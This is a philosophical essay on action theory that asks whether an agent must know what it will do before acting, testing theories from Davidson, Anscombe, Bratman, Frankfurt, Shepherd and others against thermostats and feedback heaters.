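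Language models also show signs of planning, but these depend on the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a couplet, activates features for possible rhyme words before it starts the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports on linear probes trained to predict later tokens (words or parts of words) from a model's internal state while it continued ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token was.

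## Must an agent know what it will do before doing it?

The Sokoban network works out a route before it acts, but people do many things on purpose without planning them first. Someone who catches a falling cup, for example, has no time to plan. Philosophers of action try to explain why catching the cup is something the person does, while a sneeze is something that happens to them. If that explanation had to include a plan made beforehand, or knowledge of what is about to happen, a thermostat could hardly count as doing anything.

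The most widely held theory of action does not require an agent to know what it will do before doing it. Davidson proposed in 1963 that an action is intentional only if a suitable reason causes it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) describes such a reason as a favourable attitude towards a kind of action, combined with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, you flip a switch because you want a lit room and believe that flipping the switch will light it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard theory, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to have agency. The thermostat fits the standard theory fairly easily if its stored setting of 20 counts as a want and its sensor reading counts as a belief, so more demanding theories are a better test.

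### Knowing without looking

Anscombe, who devised the example of the shopping list, required more. In her view, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and a person can reject the question by replying, "I wasn't aware I was doing that." One action fits many descriptions, and a person may know it under only some of them. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. He is then intentionally sawing a plank, but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

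Xu separates three claims that Anscombe makes about people's knowledge of their own actions. The first is that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. The second is that they know it without observation, much as you know whether your leg is bent without looking. The third is that their knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge is "derived from the objects known".

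The set point of a feedback device has the causal direction that Anscombe describes, because it helps to cause the room's warmth and doesn't come from observing the room. The device looks like the opposite case because all its information about the room comes through the other number in the loop, the sensor reading. If someone holds the sensor at a constant temperature, the device goes wrong.

Anscombe also gave observation a role. People can write with their eyes shut and still say what they are writing, though the result may be hard to read. She thought that observation generally helps us act in the way that eyes help us write. On this view, knowing the aim and observing the progress can easily coexist, and a feedback loop is a fair model of how they do. (Rosenblueth and colleagues had remarked in 1943 that what we choose in a voluntary action is a purpose, not a movement.)

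In another of Anscombe's examples, a man directs the construction of a building that he can't see. He receives no reports and relies on imagination to give every order in the right sequence. She calls his knowledge of what is being done practical knowledge. He is like the replay heater, which sent every command on its list while the room cooled to 13 °C. If the builders misunderstand an order, he will go on thinking that they are building the second floor when there is no first floor. Anscombe would say that the mistake is then in the performance and not in his judgement, as with the margarine. She may be right, but he no longer knows what is happening on the site, which he could have learned from a single report.

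The main difficulty is showing that a thermostat knows what it is doing under a description. While its furnace burns, it is warming the room, drying the air and keeping the pipes from freezing. Warming the room fits the control loop best, since the loop responds when the temperature falls but not when the air gets damp. But asking "Why?" yields no reasons. A householder can say that they moved the lever to light the furnace, lit the furnace to warm the study, and warmed the study to work there, and each answer gives a reason for the step before. In the thermostat, each event only causes the next, as the contacts close, the valve opens and the room warms.

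*Intention* takes the phrase about causes from Thomas Aquinas. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on that part of the book, argues that Anscombe meant two kinds of cause. The agent's knowledge helps to bring the action about, and it also makes the action the kind of action it is. A set point does a little of both. Suppose two identical heaters are running at full power in rooms at 10 °C, one with its dial at 15 and the other at 25. Both give out the same heat, and only the ddial settings make one of them a case of heating a room to 15. But the set point lacks understanding. The chapter concludes that even people don't strictly have to know what they are doing to do it intentionally.

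### Ten legible copies

Davidson's carbon copier is the usual reason for rejecting Anscombe's first claim. A man writes hard on a stack of paper, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but he isn't at all confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If ten legible copies come out, he has made them intentionally, although he didn't know he was making them. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, defends Anscombe but thinks another objection is even stronger: while someone is still acting, there is no fact yet about whether they will succeed, so they can't know that they will.

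Anscombe's observation that people can be doing things they never finish suggests a reply to this second objection. A woman is crossing the road even if a bus hits her halfway. Similarly, a heater can be warming a room to 20 °C even if the power will fail at 15 °C. Knowing what one is doing therefore needn't include knowing how it will end. This reply doesn't help much with the copier, because he doubts whether he is marking the tenth sheet even as he writes.

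The philosopher Michael Thompson answered that someone making ten copies would ordinarily check the bottom sheet and, if it was too faint, go over the writing again or start a new stack. Such a person does know that they are making ten copies, because they will carry on until they have them. Someone who has only one try and can't check the result is more like a lottery winner, who doesn't win intentionally.

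Suppose each try has a 60% chance of producing ten good copies. Someone who gets only one try should be 60% confident of success. Someone who can check the result of each try, and has enough paper for five, can be 99% confident before starting, but can't say how many tries it will take. Similarly, the designer of the heater with integral action can promise that it will reach 20 °C, but not which commands it will issue along the way. In unpredictable surroundings, an agent can often know in advance what it will achieve only if it can observe its results as it goes.

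Even so, Thompson's reply doesn't answer Davidson's example. A 60% chance that depends on how firmly the man presses is very different from a lottery ticket, and it is natural to say that he made the copies intentionally. It seems that agents usually, but not always, know what they are doing when they act intentionally.

### What an intention settles

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) gives intentions a different role, as parts of plans that are usually partial. Suppose a householder decides on Monday to host a dinner on Friday. They can then stop weighing the dinner against other options and think about whom to invite and what to cook. The decision also rules out a concert that evening. They will not reconsider it unless something important changes, because people have limited time to think and because the guests and the householder's later plans depend on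 it.

*The Observation-Thought-Decision-Action Cycle*, a lecture for philosophy students, builds Bratman's idea into a program for a fox that wants a crow's cheese. The program updates the fox's beliefs, lists its desires, selects one as its intention, finds a plan and carries it out. These steps take time, and the world may change in the meantime. If the fox kept recalculating its desires, it would never do anything else. But it does need to check for changes, because otherwise it would praise the crow and then try to pick up the cheese whether or not the crow had dropped it.

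A set point performs some of these functions. It settles how warm the room should be until somebody moves the lever. It also resists reconsideration, but only because the thermostat cannot reconsider. The householder would reconsider if the heat were making guests ill, and Bratman's theory concerns when it is reasonable to do so.

The set point is also partial, in a weak sense, because it doesn't settle each command until the reading arrives. Some programmable thermostats come closer to filling in a plan. They learn how quickly the house warms up and work back from the time the householder wants it warm. The heated room takes three steps to get from 10 °C to 17 °C, so to reach 17 °C by six o'clock, the heater must come on three steps earlier.

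The clearest difference between set points and intentions is that set points do not have to be consistent with each other. In the two-device room, the heater and cooler both ran indefinitely when the heater's limit was 23 °C and the cooler's was 22 °C. On Bratman's theory, a person who intended to keep the same room above 23 °C and below 22 °C would be irrational not to give up one of those intentions.

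Bratman's theory distinguishes a detailed set of steps from a commitment, although the word "plan" is used for both. The replanning heater has a detailed plan at every step but isn't committed to it, because it discards all but the first command. The thermostat is committed to 20 °C even though it has no plan for reaching that temperature.

### Intentions that start with the action

Bratman's account suits planned actions, such as having a dinner, better than quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup. In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguished a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which exists only while the person acts. Someone lost in thought may get up and pace the room without first deciding to. A prior intention to drive to the office needn't include each change of gear, though the driver changes gear intentionally.

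Searle used a case from William James to show that an intention in action can occur without the intended movement. A patient with no feeling in one arm closes his eyes, and the doctor holds that arm down and asks him to raise it. When the patient opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that the arm hasn't moved. The case also suggests that when we aren't looking, we depend heavily on sensory nerves in our limbs to know how we are moving.

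Like an intention in action, a controller's command starts with the action and needs nothing earlier. If someone has cut the wire to the heater, the controller still sends a command of 4, just as the patient still tries to lift his arm. But for Searle, the content of an intention in action determines that it succeeds only if the arm goes up and the intention itself makes it go up. A command of 4 specifies an amount of heat but doesn't require that the command itself cause it.

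Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) divides intentions into three levels. A distal intention settles what to do and why, perhaps days ahead. A proximal intention fits the action to the present situation and starts it. A motor intention specifies the movement itself, in more detail and faster than people can usually notice. The householder decides in the morning to have a warm study that evening, gets up at six to warm it, and turns the lever with a particular grip. Each level has its own monitoring and correction, rather like Powers's layers of loops. Impulsive and routine actions can occur without a distal intention.

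Dividing intentions in this way raises the question of how the levels connect, which Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia called the interface problem. People can put a distal intention into words, but "pick up the cup" doesn't specify how wide to open the fingers. The motor system determines that without, as far as anyone knows, using anything like a sentence. If the two levels use formats as different as written directions and a map, it is unclear why they reliably agree.

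A thermostat's maker prints a scale beside the lever to match the temperature the householder has in mind, say 20 degrees, to the angle the mechanism holds. If the scale is off by two degrees, the loop still works perfectly but keeps the room at the wrong temperature. People have to calibrate through practice. Mylopoulos and Pacherie have suggested that practice leaves us with motor schemas, general patterns of movement that connect with concepts and yield specific commands. The nature of the motor format remains an open question, and the two have a forthcoming paper on it with Joshua Shepherd.

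The experiments on reaching for moving targets make the gap between words and movement look narrower. If the motor system works by feedback with no stored path, the words only need to identify a cup, and the eyes can supply its position. But this doesn't explain why someone grips a cup one way to drink from it and another way to wash it.

### Guidance instead of a plan

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens, not because of what comes before it. Aguilar (2021) points out that Frankfurt identifies agency itself with this guidance, so any difficulty in explaining guidance is a difficulty for the whole idea of action.

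Frankfurt starts by defining purposive behaviour with two conditions. The behaviour must be open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference must not also explain the adjustments. A leaky shed fails the second condition because heat flowing through its walls explains both why it cools on a cold night and why it warms the next day. A thermostat passes because heat escaping through the walls explains why the room is cold but not why gas is burning.

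A system can guide its behavior without making any adjustments. In an example that Di Nucci quotes, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to intervene. Similarly, when it is 20 °C both outside and in the room, a thermostat with integral action sends its heater a command of 0, so the heater gives off no more heat than an unplugged one. If the temperature outside fell to 10 °C, the room with the thermostat would return to 20 °C, while a room with an unplugged heater would cool to 10 °C. On Frankfurt's view, only the first room's temperature is under guidance, even on the mild day.

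Di Nucci uses guidance to attack the standard theory. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves the climber that his grip loosens. His reason caused the result he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally. A thermostat can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone turns the lever to 20 so roughly that it snaps and jams the gas valve, and the flame happens to hold the room at 20 °C. Turning the lever has produced the right temperature, but nothing guides the temperature now, so it will change with the weather.

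Defenders of the standard theory reply that the reason or intention must also sustain and guide the action to the end. Di Nucci thinks that this concedes the point, since control now explains what makes something an action. That doesn't seem to follow, because a theory can require both a reason and control. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in recent versions of Frankfurt's approach and argues that Anscombe's deals better with passive, automatic and habitual actions.

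Frankfurt applied the idea of guidance to animals as well as people. A spider walking across the floor is moving its legs, but if a boy ties strings to them and pulls, the same movements merely happen to it. Since spiders presumably have no intentions, Frankfurt concluded that intention can't make the difference. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers its students to research on spider cognition. The question is serious because some jumping spiders will study a scene and then take a long detour during which their prey is out of sight.

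### How much control does a thermostat have?

Control comes in degrees. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. The result matches his intention exactly, but he lacks control because he couldn't do it again if the ball came in an inch higher. Shepherd measures an agent's control by how often its behaviour would match the plan in its intention across a large and sensibly chosen set of circumstances. Suppose Bill tries for the bullseye 100 times. He hits it 11 times, gets within an inch 46 times and gets within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is then 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close a match is required.

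To apply the measure to the heated room, suppose the aim is 20 °C and the circumstances are steady outdoor temperatures of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 °C.

| Heater | Settles within 1 degree of 20 | Settles within 2 degrees of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.8 a step | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Proportional feedback | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Feedback with integral action | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Shepherd wants enough cases for good statistics, and five kinds of weather are too few, but adding more in the same range wouldn't change the ranking. By this measure, a thermostat with integral action has far more control over the temperature than Bill has over his darts.

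Control of this kind doesn't require knowledge of what one is about to do. Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, reject theories that explain control by what the agent knows. One critic also questions whether intentional action depends on reliable control, describing a would-be murderer with severe tremors who shoots blindly into a dark room and happens to kill the victim. He couldn't do it reliably, but a court would readily call it murder.

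Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, says that engineers and biologists are right to speak of control in systems that aren't agents, but doesn't conclude that thermostats are agents. An agent exercises control only when its behaviour serves a state that represents something as to be done, helps bring that thing about, and belongs to the agent rather than to a part of it. The early stages of vision are under control in the engineers' sense, but the person doesn't exercise that control.

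The book doesn't define agency either. It says that agents typically behave in ways that make sense by standards that apply to them, and meet those standards fairly reliably. Reliability isn't enough by itself. Shepherd imagines a thing that can only slide in one direction along a surface and needs to fall into a gap. Every so often it does, but this isn't a step towards agency. A paramecium, which backs away from an obstacle and sets off again at a new angle, is at least closer to being an agent, and the philosopher Tyler Burge thinks it already has a primitive kind of agency.

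### What would make the guidance its own?

When the light fades, your pupils widen to compensate. Frankfurt counts this as purposive movement, but it is guided by a mechanism inside you and not by you. A thermostat responds to a cold room very much as pupils respond to a dark one, but it has nothing corresponding to the person. In a person, we can ask whether the mechanism or the whole guides a movement. Part of the answer may be that the rest of the person can affect a movement such as catching a cup, for instance on noticing that the cup is full of boiling water. A thermostat with one loop has nothing outside that loop that could interfere.

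An agent's behaviour won't settle whether it must know what it will do before doing it. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) identifies goal-directed things by their persistence and plasticity, as in a beetle that moves away from a dung pile wherever it starts. A thermostat connected to a furnace also shows persistence and plasticity.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), look instead at how the system is organised. They require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings as an individual, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. Their examples show how a system can fail just one of these conditions.

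| System | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent can be the active source of a movement without supplying its energy. A person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air, but the diver's muscles started the fall. Likewise, a gliding bird acts by making small wing movements that exploit the wind, so the vulture that Rosenblueth and colleagues had to class as passive counts as purposeful again.

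The thermostat meets this condition because it opens a valve to change how the house gains heat. It fails the other two. People decide where it begins and ends, and Pearson's textbook could count the furnace as part of the plant without error. The householder sets the norm of 20 °C, and a freezing house is a failure only for the householder.

In the full definition, an individual is a network of processes, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. The agent must also regulate its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps keep some of those processes going. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that an agent doesn't have to be alive.

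A portable gas heater comes close to meeting this definition. Its pilot flame warms a junction of two metals, which produces a small current that holds the gas valve open, so the flame and the open valve depend on each other. Suppose the heater burns butane, which barely evaporates below 0 °C, and stands with its bottle in a shed that would otherwise freeze. If a thermostat makes the heater burn more gas when the shed cools, the heater keeps the butane warm enough to evaporate and so keeps its own fuel flowing.

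Barandiaran and colleagues could object that the heater needs only to stay above freezing, so a setting of 20 °C is still somebody else's norm. They add in a note that a part acts on the agent as an outside constraint if it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. But an engineer could remove the dial and make the heater burn harder only when the gas pressure fell. It would then regulate itself by a condition of its own survival. Either such a heater is an agent in a very minimal sense, or the definition should also require something the heater can't do, such as replacing its own worn parts.

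The note also implies, oddly, that if the brain contained a thermostat with one fixed set point, as the older account of body temperature supposed, shivering would be imposed on the animal from outside its agency, even though it keeps the animal alive. Thresholds that shift with infection and shock fit the definition better. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still treats agency as organised autonomy, ranging from the first cells to human beings, and argues that describing such systems requires the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons.

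Only agents towards the human end of that range act for reasons or know what they are about to do. The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions for agency, but each time it tumbles, its new direction is random, and nothing in the bacterium or anywhere else determines it beforehand.
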